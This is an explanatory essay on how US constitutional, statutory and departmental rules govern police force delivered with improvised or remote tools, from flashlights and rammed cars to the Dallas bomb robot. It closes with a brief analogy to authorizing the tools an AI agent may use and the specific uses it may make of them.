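# How police law governs improvised and remote force, and what it suggests for authorizing AI agents

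## Police force, its tools and the layers of rules

Police officers may use physical force within limits set by the Constitution, legislatures, elected local bodies and their own departments. Most of those limits assume the officer is standing in front of the person and holding a department-issued weapon, but the officer may be somewhere else or may be using an improvised weapon.

The Baltimore Police Department's *Batons* (2024) lists three authorized batons, specifies the dimensions of one of them (the wooden espantoon) down to the diameter of the grip, and requires officers to train with batons every three years. The list does not include flashlights. Officers carry them to see in the dark, but an officer holding one when a fight starts may well hit someone with it. The difference doesn't matter to the person who is hit, and Baltimore treats a blow to the head with either object as deadly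 force.

An officer standing at a barricaded suspect's door may fear a shot through it, while an operator who has sent a robot there watches a screen and is in no danger. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari point out in *Regulating Police Robots* that departments write their policies and training for officers who are at the scene and may fear for their safety, an assumption that remote force calls into question.

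### Force and the things that deliver it

*Use of force* means police physically coercing a person, by hand or with any object, animal or machine. Departments tend to define it broadly. The Minneapolis Police Department's *5-310* (2026), which covers batons, includes pain or injury from "any weapon, substance, vehicle, equipment, tool, device or animal" and some threats, such as pointing a weapon. The rules therefore still apply when an officer uses an object they don't list.

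*Deadly force* is force that creates a substantial risk of death or serious injury, whatever the tool. A California statute reproduced by FindLaw defines it in nearly the same words and gives firing a gun as one example. Minnesota's statute also requires that the officer either intend to cause death or great bodily harm or should reasonably know of the risk. Baltimore's police department includes any force likely to kill or seriously injure, intended or not. The three definitions would classify some accidents differently, but none of them requires a gun.

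A *less-lethal weapon* is one meant to stop a person without killing, such as a Taser, pepper spray or an impact round. The label describes the weapon's design, so it doesn't determine whether a particular use was deadly. The Minneapolis Police Department's *5-301* (2021), since replaced, defined such a weapon as one without a reasonable likelihood of creating a substantial risk of death or great bodily harm. The department now prefers the term "intermediate weapon" and defines it by intent instead of likelihood, as a weapon not intended to kill or seriously injure. The current policy includes batons in that class but warns that a baton can kill, depending on how the officer uses it.

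A *repurposed tool* is an object or system used for a purpose other than the one it was made or approved for. Baltimore uses the term "improvised impact weapon" for the flashlight case, as does the Stanford Center for Racial Justice (2022) in its model policy for departments. Baltimore is concerned partly because these objects can be unpredictable, fail to work, or do far more damage than the officer expected, as a board with a nail in it would. A patrol car also becomes a repurposed tool when an officer drives it into another vehicle to injure or stop the person inside, unless the department has approved that use.

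A *remote tool* is a device, such as a ground robot or drone, that acts where its operator is not present. It need not be autonomous. According to Isaacs and colleagues, people steer most bomb-disposal robots from a distance, sometimes with a little help from the machine, such as swerving to avoid a collision. Other robots travel to a chosen spot by themselves while an operator watches and can override them. With the most autonomous robots, the operator sets a general goal, such as patrolling an area, and the robot works out the movements.

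A tool can be both repurposed and remote. The best-known American example is the bomb-disposal robot that Dallas police loaded with explosives in 2016 to kill a gunman.

### Four layers of rules

Four kinds of rules apply to an American officer's use of force. They differ in who writes them, when they take effect and what happens to someone who breaks them.

The Constitution is the most general layer. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable seizures, and courts apply it to police force by asking whether a reasonable officer could have used that force in the circumstances. An injured person enforces the right by suing, usually under 42 U.S.C. § 1983, a federal statute that allows suits against people who use state authority to violate federal rights. The suit comes after the injury and can end in damages, but it gives little guidance to an officer deciding which tool to use.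 The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Authorization and Standard for the Use of Force* describes the constitutional standard as a minimum threshold for liability and observes that the Supreme Court has not specified when officers may use force. Even a plaintiff who proves excessive force can lose, because qualified immunity spares officers from paying damages unless earlier law clearly established that what they did was unlawful.

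Statutes can authorize police to use force, whereas the Constitution only limits it. The Minnesota statute quoted in the Minneapolis Police Department's *5-301* (2026) allows public officers to use reasonable force when they make a lawful arrest, carry out legal process, enforce a court order or perform another legal duty. Legislatures can also ask for more restraint than the Constitution does. California's did so in 2019, and the current text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Penal Code § 835a* (2026) states the lawmakers' intent that officers use deadly force only when necessary. Legislatures can also regulate a department's own policies, as Minnesota does by requiring the Minneapolis department to have a written force policy and enforce it.

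Approval by an elected body is a different kind of control because it applies to equipment before anyone uses it. California's AB 481 requires a police agency to get its governing body's approval before acquiring "military equipment", according to the digest of the California Legislature's *AB2014*, a bill to amend that law. The governing body gives approval by passing an ordinance that adopts an equipment-use policy, a written rule on the equipment and its uses. The California Attorney General's *Guidance re: AB 481* (2024) defines the governing body as the elected body that oversees the agency, or an appointed body if no elected one oversees it directly. For a county sheriff, it is the board of supervisors.

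California's list of military equipment includes remotely piloted ground and aerial vehicles, so a city council may debate a police robot years before a case about it reaches court. Flashlights never go before the council, so this layer covers many remote tools but misses most improvised ones. Some American cities may have no such procedure, and Isaacs and colleagues call the regulation of police robots "anemic".

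Departmental policy is the layer of rules that officers work under day to day, and it can cover details that courts and legislatures seldom address. Baltimore, for instance, forbids baton strikes on a person who is visibly frail or in danger of falling from a significant height, unless deadly force would be justified. Policy can also forbid what the law allows. When Minneapolis wrote its 2021 policy, Minnesota law permitted choke holds in deadly-force situations, but the department banned them. Its current policy explicitly describes its standards as stricter than the legal minimum. Officers who violate them can expect corrective action or discipline, up to dismissal.

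Police departments add their own rules on force to those already set by law. The California Highway Patrol's manual lists the Fourth Amendment, the state penal code and a Supreme Court decision as the legal standards for force, then adds the department's own procedures. Departments vary in how much they add. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice collected the policies of the 100 largest US cities in 2023 and found that 48% of the departments had some version of a rule that force must be necessary, which goes beyond the constitutional minimum, and 79% required officers to try de-escalation before force.

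### When force breaks policy but not the Constitution

Force can violate departmental policy and still be constitutional, as in the case of Dean Christiansen, who fled from police in his truck in 2019. Christopher Eral, an officer in Sioux City, Iowa, ended the chase by striking the truck with his car at eighty to ninety miles an hour, a technique police call a PIT maneuver. The truck spun into a ditch and hit a light pole. Christiansen sued, alleging that department policy barred the maneuver above forty miles an hour or near fixed objects, that the officers lacked the required authorization, and that Eral knew this.

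The federal appeals court accepted these allegations as true for the appeal but ruled against him. In *Christiansen v. Eral*, Judge Arnold (2022) wrote that Eral might face internal discipline, but that the Constitution does not "rise and fall with the whims" of each department. Only the Constitution and laws create legal rights, and departments may hold their officers to stricter standards than those require.

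An officer can also follow every departmental rule and still violate the Constitution. In a 2017 decision quoted by the trade publication Police1, another federal appeals court called compliance with department rules "neither sufficient nor necessary" under the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court treated training similarly in *City and County of San Francisco v. Sheehan*, where Justice Alito wrote for the Court that officers do not lose qualified immunity merely because they failed to follow their training.

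Keeping the layers separate has a practical benefit. If every departmental restriction became a ground for a constitutional suit, a cautious city would have a reason to write fewer of them. The drawback is that people like Christiansen must leave enforcement of the broken rule to the officer's employer. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice, in *Do Use of Force Policies Matter in Excessive Force Cases in Federal Court?*, reports that a court may admit a departmental policy as evidence of what a reasonable officer would do, though some courts exclude it. Even if a judge admits the policy, it will probably not decide the case.

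Use-of-force policies may influence how officers act more than how courts rule. The center cites several decades of research linking more restrictive policies to fewer police killings, with no increase in crime or harm to officers. This is a correlation, and a city that tightens its rules may well change its training and leadership in the same years, so the written rules probably account for only part of the reduction.

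### AI agents and their tools

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. A person typically states the goal and leaves the steps to the agent. The tools are mostly ordinary programs that read files, search databases or send email. A *tool call* is a single use of a tool with specific inputs, such as the name of the file to delete.

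*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from office work. A user asks an assistant to prepare a report from approved records, have it reviewed and send it to a particular recipient. The assistant can process the records locally or use a hosted service, which means handing the records to another party. The user gets a report either way, and may never have considered that the assistant could use a hosted service.

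A *permission*, as Zhou and Zhang use the word, covers a specific operation or kind of access that a policy allows. An *approval* is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step. An agent can have a tool available without having either. It may also have permission to read a document but not to send it to anyone. Under *least privilege*, an old principle in security engineering, a program or agent holds only the permissions that its present task needs.

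### Permission for a tool and permission for a use

Police departments and people who deploy AI agents both give permission for tools, but the harm comes from how those tools are used. Permission for a tool settles who may hold and operate it. For example, a certified officer may carry a baton, and an agent may call the email program. Permission for a particular use has to specify more, including the purpose, target, amount and conditions.

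An officer can misuse an approved tool, or use an unapproved tool in an otherwise acceptable way. On Christiansen's account, Eral used a department car to perform a maneuver that the department allowed, but at about twice the permitted speed. An officer who strikes an attacker on the leg with a flashlight is using an unapproved tool, but the same blow with a baton might have been within policy. Checking only whether the tool was approved would catch the flashlight strike but not Eral's excessive speed.

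Police departments have partly shifted from regulating tools to regulating their uses. In Minneapolis, an officer must justify each baton strike as a separate use of force. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to judge each tool call by its inputs, as well as checking whether the agent may use the tool. Isaacs and colleagues similarly think it makes little sense to evaluate police robots in the abstract, and sort them by what police do with them: responding to calls, enforcing laws, patrolling, or using force. One drone could do several of these jobs in a week.

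Rules that permit specific tools persist because they are easy to write and check. A council can count its robots, and a developer can list the programs that an agent may call. But the uses of even a simple tool can't all be listed. Baltimore's policy on the baton runs to seven pages, and an email program can send any text to any address. Anyone who permits uses rather than tools has to foresee those uses or name someone to decide on the ones nobody foresaw.

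## Judging force delivered with an object made for something else

When an officer hurts someone with an object that no policy covered, a court may have to decide whether the force was lawful. American courts apply the same reasonable-officer test, known as *objective reasonableness*, to improvised weapons as to any other police use of force. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court adopted this test for every claim of excessive force during an arrest or stop, whether or not the force was deadly.

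Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a convenience store for orange juice. He saw a line and hurried out, which a police officer named Connor found suspicious enough to stop the car. Backup officers handcuffed Graham, shoved his face against the hood and threw him headfirst into a police car. He suffered a broken foot, and it turned out that nothing had happened at the store.

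The lower courts had considered, among other things, whether the officers acted "maliciously and sadistically". The Supreme Court told them to disregard motive, good or bad, and decide whether the force was reasonable. Judges must also take the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight.

A court applying the test first decides whether the officer seized the person. It then weighs the severity of the crime, the threat the person posed, and any resistance or flight.

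### Whether the officer seized anyone

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures, so a person hurt by police has no claim under it unless they seized her. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Torres v. Madrid* (2021), two officers fired thirteen shots at Roxanne Torres as she drove away from them and hit her twice. She kept driving, and police didn't arrest her until the next day. The officers argued that they hadn't seized her because they never gained control of her. The Court ruled five to three that an officer seizes a person by applying physical force to her body with intent to restrain her, even if she gets away.

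The officers' use of bullets instead of their hands made no difference. Chief Justice Roberts could find no old case of an arrest by gunfire; the closest was from 1605, when officers arrested the Countess of Rutland for debt by touching her with a mace. He recalled a man who denied laying hands on a priest because he "had only cudgelled and kicked him", and he saw no basis for separating a grasping hand from other means of applying force.

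Police can also seize a person by blocking the way. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police used a tractor-trailer to block a highway in front of a fleeing driver, who crashed into it and died. The Court treated the crash as a seizure because the police had put the truck there to stop him.

Force counts at this step only if officers apply it to restrain someone, which excludes accidental force and force used for another purpose. Judges infer the purpose from what the officers did, so the rule doesn't bring back the inquiry into private motives that *Graham* ruled out. Roberts declined to say how the rule applies to pepper spray, flash-bang grenades or lasers.

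The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has since ruled on some of them. *Puente v. City of Phoenix* (Stevenson, 2025) held that Phoenix police did not seize protesters by dispersing them with tear gas and flash-bangs, because the police wanted the crowd to leave. The protesters could still invoke the Fourteenth Amendment, but they then had to show that the police conduct "shocks the conscience", which requires an intent to harm unless the officers had time to deliberate. Police who fire the same gas into a house to bring out a man they mean to arrest face the stricter Fourth Amendment test.

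### Severity, threat and resistance

Once there is a seizure, the court weighs the intrusion on the person, including the type and amount of force, against the government's interest in using force. *Graham* lists three considerations for the government's side: how severe the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to the officers or others, and whether he was actively resisting arrest or trying to flee. FLETC's *Part II*, a text from the federal government's police training centers, compares these factors to a checklist of possible justifications and warns that the list is incomplete.

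Severity usually means the seriousness of whatever led to the stop or arrest. FLETC's *Part II The Objective Test* teaches officers that a more severe crime generally allows more intrusive force. The Supreme Court had set one important limit on this four years before *Graham*.

*Tennessee v. Garner*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1985, arose from a police shooting in Memphis in 1974. Officer Elton Hymon was looking for a burglar behind a house at night when he saw Edward Garner at a chain-link fence. Hymon shone a flashlight on him, saw his face and hands but no weapon, and was "reasonably sure" that Garner was unarmed. When Garner began to climb the fence, Hymon shot him in the back of the head. Garner, who was carrying ten dollars and a purse from the house, died.

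A Tennessee statute let officers use "all the necessary means" to arrest a suspect who fled. The Supreme Court held it unconstitutional as applied to deadly force against unarmed suspects who pose no danger. An officer may use deadly force to stop an escape only with probable cause to believe that the suspect threatens serious physical harm to someone, which burglary alone does not establish. The officer must also give a warning where feasible.

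Tennessee argued that its rule came from the common law, which had long allowed deadly force against fleeing felons. Justice White answered partly by pointing to changes in weapons. The rule arose when officers could rarely kill except in a hand-to-hand struggle, and police did not carry handguns until the latter half of the nineteenth century. Once they did, the same rule permitted killings that would rarely have been possible before.

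White also consulted police departments' own policies. In one survey, 86.8% of departments explicitly did not allow deadly force against every fleeing felon. The policies of this large majority helped persuade the Court that police could work effectively without such force, although a single department's policy couldn't help Dean Christiansen win his case over the crash in Iowa.

The Ninth Circuit considers the immediate threat the most important factor. That factor was also decisive in *Howell v. Municipality of Anchorage* (2024), in which a federal district judge in Alaska found that police had used excessive force in a standoff. The SWAT team fired standard tear gas rather than improvising, and one officer testified that the operation was "almost textbook".

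In November 2018, Dan Demott, who had bipolar disorder, cornered his daughter during an argument. She called 911 and got out of the house with her children, while Demott stayed inside with a guest, Michael Girardin. Police saw a sword and a BB gun. They also knew of two real firearms in a safe, but Demott's son told them his father had lost the key. The SWAT team made dozens of loudspeaker announcements, then fired gas into the house at 11:36 p.m. Girardin came out minutes later.

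The judge found that the threat factor supported the police up to that point, because they might have been dealing with a hostage. Girardin then told them that he had seen no weapons apart from BB guns and two swords that Demott had dropped, and that Demott was heading for the crawl space. The police fired more gas less than twenty minutes after Girardin left, followed by two rounds of six canisters over the next hour and a half. They found Demott's body in the flooded crawl space at 4:15 a.m.

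The judge weighed the factors for the later force. The charges were minor, the quarrel had ended hours earlier, and Demott no longer endangered anyone. He had disobeyed many orders to come out, but he wasn't fighting anyone, so she called his resistance passive and treated that factor as neutral. The police also had up to twelve hours to make the arrest and had tried nothing suited to a man in a mental health crisis. She therefore found the later gas unconstitutional, although the same team had earlier fired the same gas into the same house.

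She awarded $150,000 in damages. The city planned to appeal, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Federal court finds Anchorage police used 'excessive force' in SWAT standoff death*.

### The moments before the force

The Anchorage standoff lasted all night, but many uses of force are over in seconds. Some federal courts used to apply a "moment of threat" rule, under which they considered only whether the officer was in danger when he used deadly force and ignored how he came to be in danger. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025).

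In 2016, Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls and told him to get out of the car. Barnes opened the door but turned the ignition back on. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. His head was above the roof, where he couldn't see inside, and two seconds after stepping onto the sill he fired the first of two shots. Barnes stopped the car before he died.

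The lower courts considered only those two seconds. They reasoned that a man clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life, so Felix won. Judge Higginbotham followed precedent in writing the appeals court's opinion, but he added a separate opinion criticizing the rule. He would have found the shooting unreasonable if he had been free to consider the whole encounter.

Justice Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that judges cannot assess all the circumstances while wearing "chronological blinders". Earlier events may show why a reasonable officer would have found an ambiguous movement threatening, or why he would have found it innocent. The Court didn't decide whether Felix acted reasonably, and sent the case back for the lower courts to consider that question in light of the earlier events.

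She also left open whether, or how, an officer's own role in creating the danger counts against him, because the lower courts had never considered Felix's jump onto the doorsill. Felix's lawyers argued that an officer who makes a mistake doesn't lose the right to defend himself. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by three colleagues, stressed that an officer has no safe choice when a driver suddenly pulls away. The officer might let the driver go, give chase, shoot at the tires or grab hold of the car, and each can get someone killed.

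Suppose an officer leaves his baton in the patrol car, gets into a fight and hits the other man with a flashlight because he has nothing else within reach. A court may now consider the minutes before the blow, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether the officer's failure to bring the baton can make the blow less reasonable.

### A patrol car used as a ram

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the repurposed tool was a police car. A Georgia deputy clocked Victor Harris at 73 miles an hour in a 55 zone, and Harris fled along two-lane roads at over 85. Deputy Timothy Scott joined the chase and, after six minutes and nearly ten miles, radioed for permission to spin Harris's car with a PIT maneuver, the technique that Christopher Eral later used on Christiansen's truck. His supervisor told him to "take him out". Scott instead rammed the back of Harris's car with his push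 bumper. Harris's car ran off the road and overturned, and he was left quadriplegic.

Harris argued that ramming was deadly force and that Scott therefore had to meet the conditions in *Garner*: an immediate threat of serious harm, no other way to prevent the escape, and a warning where feasible. Justice Scalia replied that *Garner* had applied the general reasonableness test to one case, in which an officer shot an unarmed burglar, and had not set up a "magical on/off switch" that imposes fixed conditions whenever force is deadly. The Court had only to decide if the ramming was reasonable, whether or not it was deadly force.

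Scalia then compared the risks. Ramming the car was very likely to injure or kill Harris. Letting him keep driving would endanger other motorists, the officers and any pedestrians. That harm was perhaps less likely, but it threatened more lives. Scalia also considered that Harris had chosen to flee, while the others had done nothing wrong. He concluded that Scott had acted reasonably.

The car's ordinary purpose played no part in this, and neither did Scott's permission. Scalia wrote in a footnote that it was irrelevant whether Scott had permission for the precise action he took. In the department's own review, a supervisor might still find it very relevant that Scott asked to do one thing and did another.

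The tool did count as evidence of how dangerous the force was. Scalia distinguished ramming a car at speed, which is highly likely to injure someone, from shooting a man in the back of the head, which is almost certain to kill him. By the same reasoning, nudging a car at walking pace in a parking lot is much less serious than what Scott did, even with the same vehicle and bumper.

Weighing risks in this way leaves much to the judge, and Scalia acknowledged there was no obvious way to quantify them. The appeals court had accepted Harris's account that the roads were mostly empty and that he was in control of his car. Scalia watched the police video and saw something closer to a Hollywood chase. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the video was inconclusive and would have left the question to a jury.

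### One flashlight, three kinds of force

After *Scott*, the label "deadly force" matters less to a constitutional claim than to a department, whose policy may attach strict conditions to it. The label is still useful for describing risk, and it doesn't depend on what the tool is called. For example, an officer can use the same flashlight for trivial force and for lethal force within a few seconds.

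The table applies the definitions to a heavy metal flashlight. *Intermediate force* is the class between minor and deadly force. Relying on an earlier decision about pepper spray and baton blows, the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska classified tear gas as intermediate force because it can cause significant pain and serious injury but is less severe than deadly force.

| What the officer does | Injury to expect | Class of force | Circumstances that could justify it |
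|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes a man back with the flashlight held across his chest | A bruise, or a fall | Minor physical force | He keeps stepping between officers and the person they are arresting |
| Strikes him on the thigh | Severe pain, possibly a fracture | Intermediate force | He is punching the officer |
| Strikes him on the head | A fractured skull, brain injury or death | Deadly force | He is about to stab someone |

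An officer with a baton would get the same three answers. Some departments set extra conditions for improvised weapons, but the constitutional classification can change only with the setting, not with the object itself. A push at the top of a concrete staircase may carry a substantial risk of serious injury, and a light plastic flashlight may do little harm wherever it lands.

The classification of force depends more on the risk the officer took than on the resulting injury. *Officer's Use of Less-Lethal Force That Seriously Injured Bystander* (Touchstone, 2025) describes a Ninth Circuit case from Seattle in which an officer threw a blast ball, a type of crowd-control grenade, and seriously injured a man filming near a crowd of protesters. The court held that the force was not unreasonable, because the protesters posed an immediate threat.

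Cases are harder when the blow misses its target. Suppose the officer swings at a man's shoulder, the man ducks, and the flashlight hits his head. Baltimore's definition of deadly force could cover the blow even though the officer didn't mean to hit the man's head. Under Minnesota's definition, the two sides would argue over whether the officer should have known of the risk. The man's lawyer would say that anyone who swings a metal flashlight at a shoulder should know how close it is to the head.

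Even when the class is clear, it determines only how much justification the officer needs. A blow to the head may be lawful if it stops a stabbing, and even a push may be unlawful if the person was already doing as the officer asked.

### Why new tools have little case law

Qualified immunity, which protects officers from damages when earlier law did not clearly forbid what they did, is especially hard to overcome when the tool is new. Unless the violation is obvious, courts usually look for a past case with similar facts, and there will be few or none involving a tool that police have rarely used.

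In *Mullenix v. Luna* (2015), Texas state trooper Chadrin Mullenix used an ordinary rifle in an unfamiliar way. Israel Leija was fleeing from police on an interstate at up to 110 miles an hour and had threatened by phone to shoot at officers. Other officers had laid tire spikes in his path. Mullenix decided to try to disable the car by shooting at it from an overpass, a tactic he had never trained in or tried. He asked a dispatcher to find out whether his supervisor thought it was worth doing. According to Leija's family, the supervisor answered that he should stand by and see if the spikes worked first, and Mullenix was in a position to hear this.

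Mullenix fired six shots. Four hit Leija in the upper body and killed him, and there was no evidence that any hit the engine block. The Supreme Court gave Mullenix immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that his conduct was unlawful. It warned lower courts against defining the right too generally, for instance as a right not to face deadly force unless one poses a sufficient threat. Justice Sotomayor dissented and accused the majority of approving a "shoot first, think later" approach to policing.

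Justice Scalia agreed with the result but objected to calling the shots deadly force in making an arrest, because Mullenix had aimed to stop the car. On that view, a shot at the engine that kills the driver would be labeled differently from a shot aimed at the driver. The majority didn't adopt that view. Classifying the shots by their risk avoids this problem, because bullets fired from an overpass into an occupied car moving at highway speed are likely to kill someone whatever the shooter is aiming at.

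The majority also declined to decide whether the shooting was unconstitutional, so the next trooper to try the tactic still wouldn't know from the Supreme Court's decision whether it was lawful. When the Court decided *Scott*, it still required judges to rule on the constitutional question before turning to immunity, so that the answer could guide later cases. It made that order optional in *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009). Judges can now save effort by granting immunity first, but then the law on a new tool may stay unsettled through several lawsuits.

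The Taser went through a period like this. Officers shocked a man named Olson numerous times in a scuffle, and he sued. The Alaska Supreme Court agreed that existing case law and regulations had not put the officers on notice that their use of Tasers might be excessive. Tear gas had a longer legal record by the time of the Anchorage standoff. Federal appeals courts had already condemned the use of chemical agents and projectiles against people who were suspected of minor crimes, threatened nobody and resisted only passively, so the judge denied immunity to both officers.

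How close the earlier case must be is in dispute. Eric Gomez, a Phoenix officer, shot David Saccoccio with a less-lethal round on the first night of a curfew in 2020. In *Saccoccio v. City of Phoenix* (2026), the Ninth Circuit denied Gomez immunity at that stage of the case, relying in part on an older decision about a different munition that could also cause serious injury. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (May 2026), Garcia asked the Supreme Court on Gomez's behalf to review the ruling, including the view that several cases can be read together to establish the law. Letting courts reason from one projectile to another in this way would reduce the number of lawsuits needed to establish the law for each new weapon. Otherwise, the first people a new weapon injures will probably go without damages.

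### A test that applies to everything and explains little in advance

The best argument for a tool-neutral test is that police cannot escape it by renaming their tools. A department can call a launcher "less-lethal" or a robot a "delivery device", and the court will still examine what it did to the person and why police used it. The test also covers tools that nobody had thought of when the Fourth Amendment was written. And it lets an officer in real danger use whatever is within reach, whereas a list of permitted weapons would rule out hitting someone with a flashlight to stop a stabbing.

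The reasonableness test gives officers little guidance beforehand. Scalia described judges, who have months to decide, as sloshing through a "factbound morass" when they apply it. In *Garner*, White doubted that this was a serious problem, because police already make difficult judgments in uncertain conditions and states with similar rules had not reported trouble. That reasoning is fair for a gun, which officers train with and whose effects they know, but less convincing for an object that an officer has never used on anyone. Another objection, raised in proposals to change the test for remote force, is that it was designed for officers who are themselves in danger.

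European human rights law puts more of the burden on governments to write rules in advance. In March 2006, during violent demonstrations in the Turkish city of Diyarbakır, a tear-gas canister hit thirteen-year-old Abdullah Yaşa in the face. The launcher was made to spread gas, but it had in effect fired a heavy projectile at him. In *Abdullah Yaşa and Others v. Turkey* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment. The judges accepted that police may use tear gas against a violent crowd, but objected that the officer had fired the canister in a direct, flat line, which can kill, instead of upward at a high angle, which is the proper method.

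The judges then examined the state's role. Turkish law at the time had no specific rules on firing tear-gas canisters during demonstrations, and canisters had killed two people during the same unrest. The judges inferred that officers had acted with too much independence, and that proper training and instructions would have prevented this. They told Turkey to strengthen its safeguards.

An American court would have approached the case differently. If the police were trying to disperse the crowd, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about the Phoenix protest might have ended the Fourth Amendment claim at the first step. A successful claim would have been mainly against the officer, because an American city is liable for a constitutional violation only if its own policy or custom caused it. In the Anchorage case, the judge dismissed the claim over the city's training and supervision before trial.

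The European approach gives officers rules to learn before they fire, but regulators can write those rules only for dangers they foresee. Turkey could regulate the angle at which police fired tear-gas launchers because the launchers were standard equipment. A ministry is unlikely to have written instructions for blocking a fleeing car with a parked tractor-trailer.

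## Judging force delivered from a distance

On July 8, 2016, Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman, apparently the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. The officers who set off the charge were out of his line of fire, and police had spent hours looking for a way to end the standoff. A court would apply the same objective reasonableness test that it applies to any police use of force, but judges developed that test mainly for officers who react within seconds to a danger in front of them.

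### The night in Dallas

Wanebo, then a UCLA law student, reconstructed the night from news reports and police statements in *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment* (2018). Just before 9 p.m. on July 7, Micah Johnson, a former Army reservist, opened fire on officers at a downtown protest march, killing five of them and wounding several other people. By about 9:20 he had retreated to an alcove off a second-floor hallway in El Centro, a community college, and officers were covering both ways out.

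A brick corner protected him. To reach him, police would have had to open a door a few feet from his rifle or cross about thirty feet of open hallway on the other side.

The standoff lasted more than four hours. Johnson taunted the negotiators, asked how many officers he had killed and claimed to have planted bombs. He and the police exchanged fire several times, but he didn't hit any officers during the standoff.

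Around 12:30 a.m., Police Chief David Brown left the city's emergency center for a press conference and asked for creative ways to end the standoff. When he returned fifteen minutes later, his officers proposed sending a robot around the corner with an explosive. Brown decided to approve the plan on the way to a hospital to meet the families of the dead officers. He later said he had feared Johnson would suddenly charge and kill many more people before police could stop him.

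Bomb technicians put a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot. Bomb squads keep C-4 to destroy bombs, so the explosive, like the robot, was repurposed. The technicians drove the robot down the thirty feet of hallway and around the corner while Johnson shot at it without effect. They detonated the charge just before 1:30 a.m. and killed him. About fifty students and staff were still in the building.

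Brown had asked for a plan to "neutralize" Johnson without putting more officers in danger, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. His officers' plan met both conditions. If he had also asked them to try to take Johnson alive, they might have proposed a different plan.

### Wanebo's four factors

Wanebo starts from the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Garner* that an old rule on deadly force had become much harsher once police carried guns. Guns let officers kill from a distance, but officers still needed a clear line to the target. The Dallas robot removed that limit too, so Wanebo thinks the law should change again.

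Wanebo objects to a combination of three features in the current law. Judges presume that officers decide in a split second. They don't require officers to use the least force that would work, partly because a judge with hindsight can almost always think of something gentler. And they defer to the officer's judgment. Wanebo thinks this combination is fair when an officer has two seconds to react to a knife, but not when a police department has four hours to decide what to do.

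He also criticized courts for considering only the instant before an officer fired. The Supreme Court has since rejected that practice in *Barnes*, but the rest of his criticism still applies.

His remedy, which he calls the Dallas test, would add four factors to those in *Graham* whenever police had time to think before using deadly force. It would apply beyond robots, for example to a sniper who shoots someone hours into an unchanging standoff.

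Wanebo would have judges defer less to an officer who had time to consider her options, but would leave *Graham* as it is for an officer who could only see a threat and react. Brown had time to hold two press conferences during the Dallas standoff before the explosion, so Wanebo examines the decision closely.

A long encounter doesn't always leave time to think, so Wanebo also considers whether the situation was static or fluid. During a car chase that lasts for hours, a plan to block one street becomes useless when the driver turns down another. The Dallas standoff was static because Johnson stayed in the alcove and officers held both ends of the hallway.

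Another factor is whether police had a non-lethal alternative that was available, physically usable and likely to end in a safe arrest. For example, a Taser with a range of about thirty-five feet is no use against someone farther away, and tear gas won't drive out a man wearing a gas mask. Wanebo also wants judges to consider whether the officers thought about the alternatives. News reports didn't make clear which less-lethal weapons police had at El Centro, but he rejects all the likely ones, along with waiting and further talk.

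| Alternative | Could police have used it? | Wanebo's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Taser | Only by exposing an officer to Johnson's rifle | His body armor might have stopped the probes, and a failed shock might have provoked him |
| Flashbang grenade | Possibly, by robot | It disorients people for only a few seconds, so officers would still have had to rush him |
| Tear gas | Yes, by robot | He seemed willing to die and might have charged out shooting, hidden by the gas |
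| Waiting | Yes | Johnson could have chosen when to attack or set off a bomb |
| More negotiation | Yes | Hours of talking had failed |

The remaining factor is whether the person was an imminent threat or only could have become one. Wanebo illustrates the difference with Laquan McDonald, a teenager whom Chicago police followed for nearly half a mile in 2014 while he carried a three-inch folding knife. They had called for a Taser, but another officer arrived and shot McDonald sixteen times, although he wasn't attacking or threatening anyone. A jury later convicted that officer of second-degree murder.

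Johnson was far more dangerous than McDonald, but Wanebo still finds this factor difficult. No officer was in Johnson's line of fire when the robot reached him, so Wanebo thinks this factor might have counted against the police if the rifle had been the only danger. The bomb threats change his answer because, if the threats were real, Johnson could have set off a bomb elsewhere with a phone call. Such threats are almost always empty, as Johnson's were, but Wanebo thinks police could reasonably believe them from a man with military training who had just killed five people.

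If police believed the threat, though, their plan was dangerous. Johnson might have been carrying explosives that the C-4 would set off in an occupied building. He might also have planted bombs on timers, and police were about to kill the only person who knew where they were. Wanebo therefore calls the killing reckless, but he finds it reasonable because police could see every alternative as worse. He initially believed it was a summary execution in retaliation for the dead officers, but changed his mind as he worked through the factors.

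Wanebo's conclusion is open to doubt even if his test is a good one. He himself supplies the reasons for rejecting tear gas, and he admits it is unclear whether the police thought them through, although his test makes that relevant. Brown emphasized a possible charge down the hallway, while Wanebo relies mainly on the bombs. Under *Graham* a judge can overlook that mismatch, because an officer's actual motives don't count, but it matters more under a test of how well police used their time.

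Waiting may also have been a better option than he allows. Three months after Dallas, a man in Palm Springs, California, killed two officers with an assault rifle, barricaded himself in his home and exchanged fire with a SWAT team. Police captured him alive after twelve hours. He may not have threatened to set off bombs, but few people would have predicted a peaceful surrender from him either.

### Whether the device matters

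Other commentators saw little legally new in Dallas. The law professor Michael Dorf argued in Verdict's *What’s the Matter With “Bomb Robots”?* that what mattered was whether police were justified in killing Johnson, not how they did it. He reasoned that using the robot was acceptable if shooting Johnson would have been reasonable. Dorf compared the robot to a bullet, which also kills at a distance. He thought the robot was, if anything, less frightening, because people had to act twice, first to send it and then to detonate the explosive.

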